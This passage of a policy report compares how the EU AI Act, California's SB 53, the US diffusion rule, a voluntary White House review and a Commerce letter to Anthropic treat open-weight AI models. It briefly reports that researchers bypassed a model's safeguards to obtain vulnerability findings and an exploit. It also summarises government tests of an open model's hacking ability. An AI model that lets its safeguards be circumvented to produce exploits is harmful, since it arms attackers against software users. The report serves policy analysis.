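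### Countries that depend on other people's weights

Many countries cannot train a leading model. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips used for AI. Open weights let countries without that capacity adapt a model without asking its developer for continued access. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, demand for this kind of control has grown from a niche concern into a widely shared priority.

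A country can become dependent on a model even if it is free. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the worldwide adoption of Chinese open models may change which countries rely on whom for technology. Writing in Lawfare in September 2026, Chinmayi Sharma compares the models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. It took Ethiopia years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because a country can keep and modify a downloaded model without the developer's help, though it still needs chips, engineers and eventually a newer model. Licences can matter too, since Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from high-revenue companies that sell access to Kimi K3.

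These countries now face the possibility that China will stop publishing its best models. According to The Wire China (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access, and the options included barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussion to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected China to release basic models freely, review more advanced ones and keep the most sensitive at home. They also say that openness is useful to Beijing partly because the United States lacks legal tools to regulate published weights. By that account, the exemption for published models has helped Chinese developers reach foreign users.

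Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that on 17 July Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, then for security and "controllability". Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control, and that open releases had continued. By October there were stronger signs that Beijing would restrict them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, judged that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interpreted draft Chinese export controls announced that month as a possible shift away from open weights, and considered the consequences for AI sovereignty.

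If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Rio de Janeiro could keep running the model it had built on Qwen, but the city would have to improve that model alone or start again from another developer's weights.

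## How do other rules treat open weights?

BIS exempted every published model, let the threshold rise with the most powerful of them, and allowed companies some private fine-tuning of open models. Laws in the European Union and California also measure models by the number of operations used in training, but they do not exempt the most powerful open models. The Trump administration set up a voluntary review that at first covered only closed models, and in June 2026 it restricted two models from one company by letter. It has not used operation counts.

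### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to a general-purpose model once a developer places it on the EU market, even as a free download, and wherever the developer is based. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

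Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and describe the architecture and how to use the model. They must still address copyright and summarise the training data, because nobody can tell from the weights what data the model was trained on.

This relief ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of BIS's threshold, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the Act's threshold. Kimi K3 would have crossed it after about 16 trillion tokens of pre-training, roughly what Moonshot AI used for the much smaller Kimi K2.

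The EU AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the condition for systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that a developer plans to open, because problems are harder to fix after release. Under the diffusion rule, a developer could have posted a model of any size without telling BIS first.

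The Commission can raise or lower the EU's 10^25 threshold as technology advances. The threshold is meant to follow the most advanced models, open or closed, because the underlying test is whether a model matches or exceeds them. It changes only when officials decide to change it, whereas BIS's threshold would have followed the best open model automatically.

The Code of Practice that independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025 contains something close to BIS's floating threshold. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to secure the weights of their systemic-risk models, unless a model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. BIS made the same argument about theft, but the experts compared models by capability instead of by the number of operations used to train them. A systemic-risk closed model that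 was trained very efficiently would therefore still have to be secured if it was more capable than every open model. Signatories still have to judge what "less capable" means for a model with unusual skills in one field.

The Commission was also more precise than BIS about licences. Its July 2025 guidelines say a licence is not free and open-source if it limits people to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large companies to get separate permission. Narrow restrictions to protect safety are allowed. Llama's licence fails this test because of its 700-million-user clause. Kimi K3's most likely fails too, because Moonshot AI requires high-revenue companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model. BIS would probably have treated both models as published. It was concerned with whether the public could get the file, because that determines whether a thief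 needs to steal it. European lawmakers were rewarding developers for openness, so they had more reason to ask how open a model was.

### When a modified model counts as new in Europe

The Commission's guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a developer's duties if the modification takes more than a third of the operations that went into the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

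The European test resembles BIS's cap on further training, but the two can give opposite results. If a company downloads a published model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and privately adds 9 × 10^25, it stays below the European limit of 10^26 for that model. Under the diffusion rule, on the most likely reading, it would have exceeded a cap of 7.5 × 10^25 and needed a licence to export the result. If the company instead adds 2 × 10^24 operations to Kimi K2, which took about 3 × 10^24, the European duties apply because it has added two thirds of the original training. BIS would not have controlled the new model, because the total is a twentieth of its threshold.

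Crossing the European threshold also has milder consequences. The company has to document only its own changes and the new training data, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case it also takes on the duties that apply to such models. It can still sell the model abroad. The threshold applies equally to versions of open and closed models, whereas BIS gave an allowance only to versions of published ones. Like BIS's cap, it counts only computation, so a small amount of dangerous training would fall below it.

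BIS would have benefited from fallback figures like those in the guidelines, which always give a European company a number to use, even if it is crude. An American company working out its cap under the diffusion rule might have needed *R*, the number of operations required to match the best open model with public methods, and BIS offered no default if nobody knew *R*.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS chose, and has no exception for open weights. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others to use, modify or copy, which describes publishing weights quite well.

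The duties are lighter than an export licence requirement. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments of each new model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers don't need California's permission to release a model, so a company can publish weights it has reported to be dangerous, as long as the report is honest and the company follows its own framework.

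This avoids much of the First Amendment problem that a licence to publish would raise. It also shows that BIS had an option between full exemption and control. Assuming it had the legal power, it could have asked developers of very large open models for test results before release. BIS would then at least have known when its judgement about the risks of open models was going out of date.

California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. The requirement leaves out published weights, which lawmakers recognised can't be guarded. BIS's security guidelines similarly left room for deliberate publication.

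On marginal risk, however, California took the opposite approach to BIS. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model of the kind the law regulates. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that explains the same thing, but not Kimi K3. BIS would have stopped controlling a closed model because of what people could download, while California ruled out that argument so that developers couldn't use each release to justify the next.

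Only the legislature can change California's 10^26 threshold, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates each year. The law counts later training by a developer towards a model's total, as BIS did. But it applies to those who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model appears to be outside it unless its own training exceeds that amount.

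An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated fine-tuned models differently. A covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a new covered model with its own responsible developer. That compute threshold is close to BIS's minimum cap of 2.5 × 10^25. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

No open model is known to have reached 10^26 operations, so for now SB 53 affects open developers about as little as the diffusion rule would have. SB 53 would apply to the developer of the first open model above that threshold, though, while the diffusion rule exempted published models.

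### The voluntary review of August 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days early, so officials can test its hacking abilities and help choose trusted partners to receive it first. The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the executive order also makes the threshold for covered models classified, and that officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

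Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites sources briefed on the White House's meetings with AI companies, who said a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. This definition in effect exempts open weights, as the diffusion rule did, but without a public explanation like the one BIS gave for that rule.

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons for it. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, which would make a safety review fairly ineffective, and the administration wants American companies to publish more models to compete with Chinese ones. The second reason is plausible, since the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had said the administration was very interested in building up American open source. The first is weak, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and see what the model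 does without them, and a test before release matters more when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

The exemption was in doubt almost at once. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to a WIRED report relayed in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). The White House does not appear to have announced that change since. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that there was still no public answer on which models the framework covers.

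Even if officials add open models, a threshold set at the frontier might cover few of them. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 in July, after Moonshot AI had begun selling access and four days before it posted the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the next best open model, but never ran code of its own choosing. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

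The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so they compared Kimi K3 with what those models can do rather than what customers can get from them. Kimi K3 was well short of the frontier on these results, and a review limited to frontier-level models might have missed it. But it could sometimes break into a weakly defended company network by itself, and anyone can now download it. A threshold defined by the best models rises as they improve, so open models that stay a few months behind may never be covered, however dangerous they become.

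A voluntary scheme also gives the government little influence over foreign developers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The July assessment suggests a partial substitute. If a developer sells access to a model before posting its weights, a government can test the model first without anyone's cooperation, though it can't delay the release.

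American developers have more reason to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave that view some support in July. Asked about the letter to Anthropic, he told a House committee that developers who ignore the executive order's process now understand that BIS can restrict the spread of their models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

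### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that led the company to switch off both models for everyone. The licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company's other models were unaffected.

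The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could produce the same exploit. Those models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's series of open models.

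Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which covers only what the bypass exposed, not everything Mythos can do. But if the result is right, the restriction fails the test BIS set for itself in 2025, when it saw no point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download an open one with the same abilities. The procedure for sending such a letter doesn't require Commerce to make that comparison.

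Commerce withdrew the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the restriction on Fable. In the letter granting this access, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

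Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to impose this requirement. It relied partly on a regulation about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the requirement to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented. The law firm also points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that do not treat remote use of software as an export, and to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The legal technology company Legion sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before the question was settled.

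The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests that Anthropic might have invoked the exemption for published software in section 734.7. That seems doubtful, because customers could use Fable but could not obtain the software or pass it on. The exemption would matter far more for an open model. Commerce can send this kind of letter only about items subject to the EAR, and published weights are not. It could try writing to a developer before the weights are released. The developer could reply that posting the weights would take them outside the EAR, and no court has decided who would be right.

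### One company's models or a general threshold

Mythos and Fable probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, the diffusion rule would have required Anthropic to get a licence or an exception to copy their weights abroad, but Anthropic could have kept selling access and its foreign engineers could have kept working. Commerce's letter stopped both, even though the weights had not moved. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees this as part of a wider shift from controlling things, such as weights, to controlling who uses them. Open weights don't fit that approach, because it needs a provider who can check users and turn some away.

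Unlike a threshold, a letter lets officials act within hours on evidence about a particular model, without using the number of training operations as a proxy for danger. They can also lift the restriction once the problem is fixed. If BIS had found a dangerous flaw in a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the diffusion rule would not have helped.

Any company could read the 10^26 figure in the Federal Register and plan around it, even if *R* was hard to estimate. Developers not named in a letter learn from it only that Commerce objected to one model. On the day Commerce eased the restriction on Mythos, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about the process. Kessler confirmed that such letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications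 normally go through. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

Mayer Brown describes a middle course in which BIS could publish a control in the EAR's holding category for items not yet on the main list, once officials know which technical features worry them. Companies would again have a public threshold, perhaps based on tested abilities instead of computing operations, and BIS would again have to decide whether to exempt published weights.

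| Rule | Are open weights exempt? | Does the line move? | How do modified models count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Yes, at any size | Upwards from 10^26 operations, with the best open model | Private versions of open models exempt up to about a quarter of the threshold |
| EU AI Act | From some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk | The Commission can change the 10^25 figure | New duties above about a third of the original training |
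| California's SB 53 | No | Only if the legislature changes the 10^26 figure | Covered if the modifier itself uses more than 10^26 operations |
| Voluntary US review | Reportedly yes in August 2026, with a change in preparation | Classified, but reportedly tied to the state of the art | Not public |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic (lifted) | Not addressed; published weights are outside the EAR | No line, only two named models | No general test |
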